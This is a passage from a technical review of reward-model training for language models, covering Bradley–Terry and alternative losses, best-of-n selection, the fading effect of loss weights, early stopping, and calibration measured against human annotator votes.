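Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to generate responses to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The preference labels came from an existing reward model and favored the higher-scoring response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference in scores and β sets the quality of the labels. Label error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. They also varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and repeated each setup with five random seeds.

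The reward models were small. A frozen language model turned each response into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained either a three-layer network or a set of decision trees on those numbers. They used the Bradley–Terry loss only with the network. To test a reward model, they used it to select the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and recorded the annotator model's score for the selected response.

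The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, and their lead held at every dataset size. Their performance also fell less as the labels got worse, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The Bradley–Terry models often ranked responses worse even though their loss made the right assumptions, since the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

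Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the annotator makes fewer mistakes. An annotator model that scores every response separately can easily make these comparisons, but people may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

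These runs support the claim that other losses can rank as well as Bradley–Terry. They provide little evidence about weighting, since the labels had no grades and no loss used preference strength.

### Choosing the best of n responses

For best-of-n selection, the argument is exact. If h is strictly increasing, h(r_A) is greater than h(r_B) whenever r_A is greater than r_B, so the highest-scoring response stays the same. Each prompt can even have its own h. Here are three responses with rewards of 1.386, 0 and −1, before and after some increasing transformations:

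| Reward used | A | B | C | Best of three | Apparent share, A over B | Apparent share, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.386 | 0 | −1 | A | 80% | 73% |
| 10r | 13.86 | 0 | −10 | A | 99.9999% | 99.995% |
| e^r | 4 | 1 | 0.368 | A | 95% | 65% |
| −e^(−r) | −0.25 | −1 | −2.718 | A | 68% | 85% |

If the language model happens to produce only B and C, every row picks B.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average quality of the chosen response as

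$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where u is a response's quantile among the scores for its prompt, and Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at that quantile. The scores enter only through their ranks. The formula also shows which ranks matter. With n = 64, the chosen response comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time, and with the 500 responses that Sun and colleagues used, it does so 99% of the time.

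A reward model can therefore rank most pairs correctly and still choose badly, if its errors are concentrated among the responses it scores highest. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a reward model with a rank accuracy of 0.83 chose worse responses once n passed a certain point. They also had a real reward model score answers to mathematics problems without being given the questions. Its share of correct choices peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. Such failures were rare in their tests on public data and occurred only in code generation. But they mean that average ranking accuracy, which most benchmarks report, is not quite the right target for best-of-n either.

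### Losing the order in training

The ranking argument assumes that training preserves the order of the responses. Label-dependent weights don't guarantee this, as in the example where 40 strong votes outweighed 60 slight ones. If all annotators use the same cut points, the scaled loss keeps the order, and someone who cares only about ranking has no reason to object to it. When annotators' cut points differ, the distortion can affect the ranking too.

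The ordinary loss can also fail to recover the majority's order if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe annotators' preferences. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C, with each comparison equally common. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when B scores 0.44 above A. This is because the fitted scores follow the order of the average win rates, which are 70% for B and 55% for A. One could argue that B is the better choice, even though a majority prefers A. Nishimori and colleagues' theorem appears to rule this case out, because its proof treats pairs as if the model could fit each one separately.

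Annotators' habits can cause similar problems. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators who sometimes fall back on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default is consistent, a Bradley–Terry model can fit their votes perfectly, but it ranks a pair the wrong way whenever the default outweighs the difference annotators would notice on reflection. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which preference learning often failed to recover the order.

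Other ways of collecting data keep the ranking but change what differences in reward mean. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses training pairs that match the best of N responses with an independently drawn one. If there are no ties, the learned reward keeps the true ranking. With many possible responses, this reward equals (N − 1) ln u plus a constant, where u is the response's quantile. For N = 4, the model gives a response at the 90th percentile an 85% chance of beating the median one, regardless of how people would vote.

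In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) raise a more general objection. Some responses are so similar that every network of a given kind must score them almost equally. A model that scores them exactly equally then has almost the lowest possible loss, even though it hasn't learned which is better. A low loss therefore can't guarantee a correct ranking on every dataset. They prove that requiring a minimum gap between scores restores a guarantee, and they recommend a smaller gap for responses with similar meanings. This supports using the margin loss for ranking, whatever the loss does to the probabilities. But the proof relies on a dataset containing only one nearly indistinguishable pair, and mistakes on such pairs often do little harm.

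### Uses that need more than the order

A system might ask a person to decide whenever it expects fewer than 75% of people to prefer its chosen response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* mentions a similar use, safety gating, where a system blocks or escalates doubtful outputs. In the table above, the original rewards would send the choice between B and C to a person and let the system choose between A and B. The rewards in the last row would do the opposite. If training had multiplied all the rewards by the same number, the developer could correct for it by moving the threshold, but no threshold can correct the last row because it reverses which pair has the closer rewards.

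Choosing between a safe and a risky response also depends on the sizes of the rewards. Suppose a safe response leads to outcome B, while a risky one leads to A or C with equal probability. Under the original rewards, the risky response has the higher average, 0.193 against 0. Under the rewards in the last row, its average is −1.484 against −1, so the safe response scores higher. The same arithmetic applies when a developer compares two language models by averaging rewards over prompts. If one model gives A on the first prompt and C on the second, while the other gives B on both, the transformation reverses which model has the higher average.

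Correct probabilities would not fully solve this problem, because averaging outcomes sensibly requires a measure of how much better each one is. Log-odds measure agreement instead, as the example of spelling mistakes and dangerous health advice showed.

Ranks can sometimes replace score sizes. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a system that decides whether drawing more responses is worth the wait. It replaces each score with the probability that a new response to the same prompt would score lower. If the best response so far is at the 80th percentile, one more draw raises the best response's expected percentile by (1 − 0.8)²/2, or 2 points, and the system can weigh that gain against the delay. This method needs only the order of the scores, but it values those 2 points equally on every prompt, even where all the responses are about equally good.

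*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of win rate as a reward for training policies. With a KL penalty, different increasing transformations generally produce different policies, for reasons given in the section on the KL penalty.

### Representing a divided population

A single ranking also can't show how divided people are. If 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, a system that picks the top response will always give A. Thies and colleagues argue that calibration matters here because developers who want to reflect a range of views need to distinguish consensus from disagreement.

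Halpern and colleagues address this with the kind of calibration mentioned earlier. They use a weighted set of reward functions in which, for each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that rank one answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Developers can then train one policy per reward function and show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its reward function's weight. This approach uses only the ranking from each reward function, so the probabilities come from the functions in the set and their weights rather than from reward differences.

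Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If each annotator's preferences follow some reward function, drawing k annotators at random gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k on each pair, where p is the share of the population that prefers the first response. With 25 annotators this is at most 0.01, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing reward functions that represent extreme views reduces calibration by a limited amount, although the bound is loose.

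In practice nobody has the annotators' reward functions, so the researchers add models one at a time, training each to correct the remaining error in the vote shares. They trained sets of eight models, each with 8 billion parameters, on four datasets with several annotations per pair. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking, and the gains levelled off at around six.

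A single ranking is a weak baseline because it can only predict 0% or 100%. For a pair that splits 63–37, the average majority in one of the datasets, its squared error is 0.137, while always predicting 50% gives 0.017. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a set of reward models predicts vote shares better than one well-calibrated Bradley–Terry model. The set does add several distinct and internally consistent points of view, and the models in each set ranked responses differently.

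Matching the split on every pair still leaves some disagreement undetermined. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts B first. If all six possible rankings were equally common, every pair would again split 50–50, but a third of people would put B first. Halpern and colleagues note that no amount of pairwise data can settle such questions, so developers would have to ask annotators to rank larger sets of responses or pick the best from them.

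## Whether trained networks follow the theory

The formulas for the best reward difference assume unlimited data and a network that can set every difference freely. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, most of them labelled once, and developers usually stop training well before the loss stops falling. Under these conditions, the effect of the weights depends on how long training lasts and how many of the labels the network can fit.

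### Training until every label fits

If a pair has a single vote, its Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows. Multiplying that loss by 3 makes the slope steeper but doesn't create a minimum. Suppose each pair's reward difference Δ starts at zero and moves independently under gradient descent with very small steps. It grows at a rate of w·σ(−Δ), where w is the weight, and solving for Δ gives

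$$\Delta + e^{\Delta} = 1 + w\,t$$

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. A pair with a weight of 3 is always exactly where a pair with a weight of 1 will be after three times as much training.

| Training time t | Difference, weight 1 | Difference, weight 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 3.32 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 5.69 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 8.00 | 1.16 |

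Both differences grow without limit, but the gap between them settles at log 3, or 1.10. By t = 100 the predicted probabilities are 99.0% and 99.7%. Neither is strong evidence of how many annotators prefer the winner, since each is based on one vote.

In a real network the pairs share parameters, so training has to trade them off. As the parameters grow by a factor c, the loss on a pair shrinks roughly like w·e^(−cg), where w is the pair's weight and g is the winner's lead before scaling. Suppose a strong preference has a lead of 2 and a weight of 10, and a slight one has a lead of 1 and a weight of 1. They contribute equally to the loss when c is 2.3, but when c is 10 the slight preference contributes about 2,200 times as much. With enough growth, the difference in leads outweighs any finite difference in weights, and training concentrates on the pairs with the narrowest leads. *The Implicit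 Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proved the underlying result for linear models: if some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction that makes the smallest lead as large as possible. That direction doesn't depend on the weights as long as they are positive, but a weight of zero can change it by removing a pair.

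The margin loss has the same limitation. For large Δ, −log σ(Δ − m) is close to e^m·e^(−Δ), so a margin of 3 acts like a weight of about 20. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall like a power of Δ instead of exponentially, and with these losses the weights keep their effect. If the loss falls like 1/Δ, Δ grows like the cube root of w·t, so a pair with a weight of 3 stays 1.44 times as far apart as one with a weight of 1. But with such a loss, Δ can no longer be read as log-odds.

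### Importance weighting in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights also fades in ordinary deep networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images for 1,000 passes through the data, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, most weightings produced about the same number as no weighting.

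On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's answer was a majority vote of nine networks, which averages out some randomness. The effect of the weights also faded when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, and when they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, which weighting the loss did not undo.

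They found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model, which they trained to recognise paraphrases. But under the more extreme weights, the results took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers typically trained BERT for three or four. The experiments also measured only which class a network chose, not the probability it gave. In the table above, the heavier pair's lead stays at 1.10 log-odds indefinitely, even though the choice of winner is the same.

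Later theory explains most of this. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that weights change how fast a linear model approaches its final direction, and that it converges faster when the hardest examples have the largest weights. The scaled loss usually gives larger weights to easier examples, since a much better response should be easier to recognise. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the argument in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* to very wide networks and to weights that change during training. In their setting, weighted and unweighted training end with nearly the same predictions, and a regularisation penalty changes this only if it is large enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

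### Stopping early and weight decay

Reward models rarely reach that limit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) point out in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that a reward model's loss on new data can start rising after one pass through the training set. They illustrate why with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once, there is a 27% chance that the single vote goes to the third response. If it does, fitting the data fully puts the third response's reward infinitely far above the first's. To fix this, they gradually replace the labels with the model's own predictions, so rarely compared pairs have less influence.

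Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because more epochs led to drastically higher validation loss and lower benchmark scores. With 6,766 pairs in batches of 128, that is about 53 steps. During a single epoch, every gradient comes from pairs that the network hasn't trained on yet, so on average it points toward a lower expected loss. The loss weights keep their full influence on that direction. The formula for the minimum describes where training is heading, but 53 steps may not be enough to reach it.

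Even weights that don't depend on the label can therefore affect the probabilities. For example, two kinds of pair might both split 80–20, with plenty of votes for each, but have weights of 1 and 3. If both reward differences start at zero and move independently, the predicted probability for the first kind reaches 62% when the second reaches 73%. After three times as much training, they are at 73% and 79%. Both eventually reach 80%, consistent with the proof, but a developer who stops early gets different predictions for pairs on which annotators split the same way.

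Stopping early still works better than training to the end. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study logistic regression with more parameters than examples, where the labels follow a logistic model. They prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. Without early stopping, the expected log loss on new data goes to infinity and the probabilities stay wrong. The ideal stopping time depends on the true parameters, so developers have to estimate it from held-out data. Log loss is a better measure for this than ranking accuracy, which Wang and colleagues used to make their final choice among saved models.

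A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation, or weight decay) has a similar effect to early stopping. Wu and colleagues show that stopping at time t gives roughly the same parameters as training to the end with a penalty of strength 1/t, though the two solutions can differ in size by a factor of up to 3.4 and in direction by up to 45 degrees. For a pair with a single vote, suppose the penalty is (λ/2)Δ² with λ = 0.1. The loss is then lowest at a predicted probability of 84% if the pair has a weight of 1, and 92% if it has a weight of 3. The prediction depends on the ratio of the weight to λ, so a developer could get the same 92% from an unweighted pair by cutting λ to a third of its value.

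Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting, and asked how to choose a penalty that restores the right amount. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not restore the effect, probably because it doesn't stop the parameters from growing.

The best recent evidence from language models is *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, which learned a weight for each comparison by estimating how it would change the loss on a target set. It trained a reward model with half a billion parameters for one epoch on 155,577 human comparisons. On held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs, the model's Bradley–Terry loss was 0.663 without weights and 0.557 with them. Always answering 50% would give 0.693, so the improvement is large. In a related test, models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters trained with comparison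 weights learned on the small model also did better than unweighted ones.

So weights clearly matter in reward models as developers train them, and size alone doesn't make them irrelevant. But these weights can fall to zero, a case the theory of fading weights doesn't cover. The researchers also chose them to lower log loss in a particular domain, whereas grades of 1, 2 and 3 aren't chosen for that purpose.

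### When one prediction must serve two pairs

Weights also have a lasting effect when a network can't fit every pair, as in the earlier example where one prediction had to cover two kinds of pair. For linear models, Xu and colleagues split the data into a part the model can classify perfectly and a part it can't. In the second part, the weights determine the solution no matter how long training lasts.

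Suppose annotators prefer the better response 60% of the time in one pair and 90% of the time in another, but a single parameter sets the reward difference for both. The best shared prediction is the weighted average of the two probabilities:

$$\sigma(\Delta^*) = \frac{0.6\,w_1 + 0.9\,w_2}{w_1+w_2}$$

| Weights | Shared prediction | Reward difference | Error on the 60% pair | Error on the 90% pair | Average excess log loss |
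|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 75% | 1.10 | +15 points | −15 points | 0.063 |
| 1:3 | 82.5% | 1.55 | +22.5 points | −7.5 points | 0.081 |

The last column shows how much the loss, with both pairs weighted equally, exceeds the loss that the true probabilities would give. Someone who cares three times as much about the strong pair as about the other should accept the higher figure.

Weighting can also change the ranking. If the true probabilities are 40% and 58%, the shared prediction is 49% with equal weights and 53.5% with weights of 1 and 3. This moves the prediction above 50%, which corrects the ranking for the second pair but makes it wrong for the first.

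A network with 70 billion parameters could probably learn to tell these pairs apart with enough training, but it may not have done so after 53 steps. If it hasn't, it behaves like a much smaller model. This possibility weakens the argument that modern networks are flexible enough for pair-level weights to be harmless.

### Noisier estimates and different step sizes

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. With equal numbers of each grade, it falls to 86% of the number of labels for weights of 1, 2 and 3, and to 59% for weights of 1, 3 and 10, as calculated earlier. For 300 equally noisy labels and a true share of 80%, the standard error of the estimated share rises from 2.3 percentage points with equal weights to 2.5 and 3.0 respectively.

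The ordinary loss already accounts for people agreeing more about strong preferences, so that agreement gives no reason to expect weighting to recover the lost precision. When the Bradley–Terry model is right, no choice of weights gives more precise estimates in large samples than using no weights. A label's information about the log-odds is proportional to p(1−p), which is 0.24 for a 60–40 pair and 0.0475 for a 95–5 pair. Strong preferences therefore tend to provide less information about the log-odds per label, yet the scaled loss gives them the most weight. Weighting could still improve precision if, as Wang and colleagues suspect, slight preferences contain many outright mistakes.

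Weights can also change the effective learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, doubling every weight is the same as doubling the learning rate. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, doubling the weights also halves the penalty's relative strength. With equal numbers of each grade, weights of 1, 2 and 3 average 2, while weights of 1, 3 and 10 average 4.67, so part of any difference from the ordinary loss could come from larger steps. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which weights different kinds of text in language-model pretraining, avoids this by rescaling the weights to average 1. For preference grades, that would turn weights of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

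Adam and its variant AdamW, which Wang and colleagues used, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, so they mostly cancel such a constant factor but not the variation between weights. A rough calculation suggests that when noise dominates the gradients, this variation multiplies the speed of progress by the square root of the effective-sample fraction, reducing it to 93% of normal with weights of 1, 2 and 3 and 77% with 1, 3 and 10. The scaled loss may therefore need a lower learning rate under one optimiser and a higher one under another. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) concludes that the best weights for fine-tuning language models also depend on the optimiser.

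A fair comparison has to tune each loss separately. Wang and colleagues did this by trying learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 millionths for every loss. When they trained from scratch, the ordinary loss did best at 3 millionths, the highest rate they tried, while the scaled and margin losses did best at 2 millionths. After regression training, all three did best at the lowest rate. A wider search might have narrowed or widened the scaled loss's lead of about one point.

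A weight of 3 is also not quite the same as drawing a pair three times, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. With a learning rate of 1 and a starting difference of zero, one weighted step moves the difference to 1.5. Three separate steps move it to only 1.17, because the gradient shrinks after each one. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) found in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that repeated sampling generally worked better, even though the two methods have the same expected loss.

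### What the labels measure before any weighting

Even a perfectly trained model can only recover the probability in its labels, and developers often change that probability when they prepare the data. HelpSteer2's filter for disputed pairs is a good example. Suppose 80% of a population prefers A and everyone uses the same strength of grade. The result then depends on how many annotators happened to see the pair:

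| Annotators | Chance of dropping the pair | Share of remaining labels that favour A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 98.5% | 4.16 |
| 4 | 15% | 96.8% | 3.41 |
| 5 | 0% | 94.2% | 2.79 |

With three annotators, the filter triples the log-odds of every pair, so a developer could recover the original probabilities by dividing the reward differences by 3. With five annotators, at least three always agree, so the label is the majority choice. No single correction works for a dataset that mixes three, four and five annotators per pair.

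These shifts are larger than those from the scaled loss in most of the earlier examples. In the first row, the filter raises 80% to 98.5%. If consensus labels for A have 2.5 times the average weight of those for B, weighting then raises that to 99.4%.

The filter also changes which pairs the model is trained on. With three annotators, it keeps 28% of pairs that split 60–40 and 86% of those that split 95–5, which triples the ratio of clear pairs to close ones. If the scaled loss gives the clear pairs a further weight of 3, their relative influence is about nine times what it was in the original data.

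Annotation instructions also matter. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prefer the shorter of two responses if they saw no other difference. If everyone follows that rule, all the annotators will choose the shorter response in such a pair, and a model that fits their votes will give it a probability near 1. The instructions also called for "much better" whenever one answer was correct and the other wasn't. A weight of 3 therefore reflects the developers' view of what matters as well as how strongly annotators felt.

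Selecting data by its estimated usefulness can distort preferences much further. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* compares its weights with TracIn, a method that scores each training example by its estimated influence on the target loss. Annotators had preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of all comparisons, but in 80.6% of the tenth that TracIn scored highest. A reward model trained on that tenth had a held-out loss of 1.739, far worse than predicting 50% every time. With 90% of the data kept, the shorter response was preferred in 41.7% of comparisons and the loss was 0.643. The paper suggests that the model trained on the top tenth may have learned to favour short responses, but doesn't test this directly.

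## What calibration measurements show and what can be repaired

Loss weights and filtering labels before training can both enlarge reward differences, while early stopping can shrink them. To find out how these effects combine in a particular reward model, a developer has to compare its predicted probabilities with votes on pairs it hasn't trained on.

### Calibration error, Brier score and log loss

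The simplest comparison is a reliability diagram. The developer computes the probability that the higher-scoring response wins each held-out comparison, sorts the comparisons into bins by that probability, and plots it against how often annotators chose that response. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number:

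$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 60% confident on 400 pairs and right on 58% of them, 80% confident on another 400 and right on 72%, and 95% confident on 200 and right on 85%. Its error is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

Preference datasets often list the winner first. A developer who groups the pairs in such a dataset by the predicted probability that the first response wins would find that it won 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

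As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, a model can reach a calibration error of zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, such as 72% if it is right on 72% of pairs. The measure is also noisy. If 500 pairs are spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model will have a measured error of about 3% by chance.

The Brier score and log loss also penalise uninformative predictions, but neither can reach zero when measured against individual votes that disagree. For the pair that splits 80–20, a prediction of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.160 and an expected log loss of 0.500. The prediction of 90.9% from the earlier scaled-loss example scores 0.172 and 0.556.

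A comparison of training losses has to use the ordinary log loss for every model, because different losses give different values for identical predictions. For the same eight imaginary predictions, Wang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.18 with the ordinary loss, 2.36 with the scaled loss and 2.48 with the margin loss.

### Why one vote per pair is not enough

One vote per pair, from randomly drawn annotators, is enough to test whether a reward model's probabilities are right on average. Among all the pairs it puts at 80%, about 80% of the votes should go the predicted way. But the model in the earlier example passes this test even though it gives 80% both to pairs that split 60–40 and to unanimous ones.

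A second vote makes this error measurable. Let q be the predicted probability that A wins, p the true share, and y₁ and y₂ the votes of two independently drawn annotators, with 1 for A and 0 for B. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-y_1)(q-y_2)\bigr] = (q-p)^2$$

The left side, averaged over many pairs, estimates the mean squared error of the probabilities. In the example the average is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of 20 percentage points on each pair, even though the calibration error is zero. With only one vote per pair, the closest equivalent is (q − y)². Its expected value is the model's squared error, (q − p)², plus a term for the annotators' disagreement, p(1 − p).

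Finding out which pairs the model gets wrong takes many more votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the share measured from m annotators has variance p(1 − p)/m. For an 80–20 pair, the standard error is 18 percentage points with five annotators, 9 with 20 and 4 with 100. Treating a share from a few votes as the truth also makes a model look worse than it is, a bias that Halpern and colleagues note in their own loss. With five annotators, even a perfect model would appear to have a mean squared error of 0.032 on 80–20 pairs.

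Votes from different people can't show whether the population is divided or everyone is unsure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that telling these apart requires asking the same annotators again. Suppose 80% of votes favor response A, so two different annotators disagree 32% of the time. Annotators with fixed opinions would never contradict their own earlier answers, while annotators who each pick A 80% of the time would contradict themselves 32% of the time. The gap between the rate at which annotators disagree with each other and the rate at which they contradict themselves measures how much of the disagreement is lasting.

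### Early measurements

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers checked the calibration of their reward models, which were trained with equal weight on every comparison. They plotted accuracy against the reward difference and compared it with the logistic curve, holding out 35% of the data to have enough test pairs. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, so annotators agreed with them a little more often than the models predicted.

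This is good evidence that the ordinary loss can produce meaningful probabilities in practice. The researchers relied on these probabilities, treating reward differences, win rates and Elo ratings (the scale used in chess) as interchangeable. A reward difference of 1.386 is about 241 Elo points. But roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

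The dataset also left out the weakest preferences. Under the ordered logit described earlier, with cut points at 0, ±1 and ±2, removing the "slightly better" votes turns an 80–20 split into an 88–12 split. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on the remaining votes and still overstate the size of the majority among all annotators.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) tests the margin loss on its helpfulness reward model, comparing no margin with two sets of margins. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons that each model ranked correctly.

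| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Margins raised accuracy by half a point at most, but they also pushed the scores into two extreme groups, especially when the margins were large. The researchers saw this as a reason to work on calibration in future, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

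A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Wider reward differences mean higher confidence, so if margins widen them a lot while accuracy barely changes, the model can't be calibrated both with and without margins. The Llama 2 result suggests this happens but doesn't prove it, because the histograms show scores of single responses, and two responses to the same prompt could both fall in the same extreme group.

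Elsewhere, the same paper describes Meta's reward models as "well calibrated" with human preferences, based on a plot of average reward against quality ratings on a seven-point scale. The plot shows that higher-rated responses get higher rewards on average, which would still be true if every reward were ten times as large.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and used the grades as margins. Accuracy on its test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%, and the reward differences spread out. A calibrated model that is right 61% of the time should be 61% confident on average, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.44, so most of the plain model's differences should be small. The researchers instead regard these small differences as a lack of confidence that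 needs fixing.

Other unfavourable results don't involve margins. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant on people's choices between summaries. They then translated the texts into French, Spanish and German to test the model on unfamiliar input.

| Texts to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
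|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The error was large even on the kind of data the model had trained on. Thies and colleagues suggest treating a pairwise calibration error above about 10% as clearly uncalibrated, and three of the four rows are well above that. Training with a Bradley–Terry loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model's differences are log-odds.

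### Recent measurements use correctness labels

Thies and colleagues have carried out the broadest recent study, published in 2026. They measured calibration for the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The probability that response i is the best of the four is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

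(The published formula omits the exponentials, presumably by mistake, since rewards can be negative.) They pooled the predictions for all four responses, sorted them into ten bins and compared each bin's average prediction with the share of its responses that were correct.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strong but imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small slip ruins an answer.

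These labels record which response is correct, so the results don't measure how well a reward model predicts people's votes. A model that predicts votes perfectly could still score badly. Suppose that on every prompt, 80% of people prefer the correct response to each of the three wrong ones. A reward model with the right log-odds gives the correct response a reward 1.386 higher than the others, and therefore a probability of 4/7, or 57%. Since that response is always correct, the calibration error averaged over the four responses is 21%. Doubling all the rewards cuts the error to 8%, and tripling them cuts it to 2%. A loss that exaggerates majorities could therefore appear to improve calibration on this benchmark.

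The same problem affects *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which reports calibration error on the original RewardBench. A 32-billion-parameter language model had an error of 26.7%. Training it to predict a distribution of ratings reduced this to 10.6%, and adding labels of good, normal and bad reduced it to 5.2%. The test compared ratings grouped into those same three levels with labels checked by GPT-4o and people. It shows that the ratings matched judgements of quality, but it didn't test whether they matched how voters split.

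### Tests against human disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing the probability of a vote. The researchers obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that annotators seriously disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They trained 8-billion-parameter models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, using either majority labels or every annotator's vote, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

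On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% when annotators agreed on a winner and 66% when most called the pair a tie. The model trained on every vote averaged 67% and 58%. It predicted individual votes with 65% accuracy, so its average confidence seems about right.

The model's reward differences still didn't identify which pairs were contested. If reward differences predict how people will vote, they should be smaller on pairs people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a contested pair had a smaller difference than an uncontested one, where 50% is chance. Ordinary models scored 44–49%. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards for each response scored 58–65%, so the text contains at least some information about disagreement that a single score doesn't capture.

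The researchers also tested the NVIDIA model described earlier, which was trained with the scaled loss. It scored 40%, compared with 49% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from Skywork. The NVIDIA model's average reward difference was 7.3 on pairs with an agreed winner and 3.5 on pairs that most annotators called ties. Read as log-odds, 3.5 means 97% confidence in one of two responses that people found equally good. But the scaled loss may not be the cause, because NVIDIA's developers extrapolated the model's parameters after training and the two models differ in many other ways.

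INF's reward model was also trained with strength weights. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that the model's rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.246 on a set of 500 pairs to 0.108 on a more disputed subset. Language models without strength weights also declined. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.431 to 0.250. Any predictor would probably do worse after the clearest cases are removed, so the drop is weak evidence about the weights' effect.

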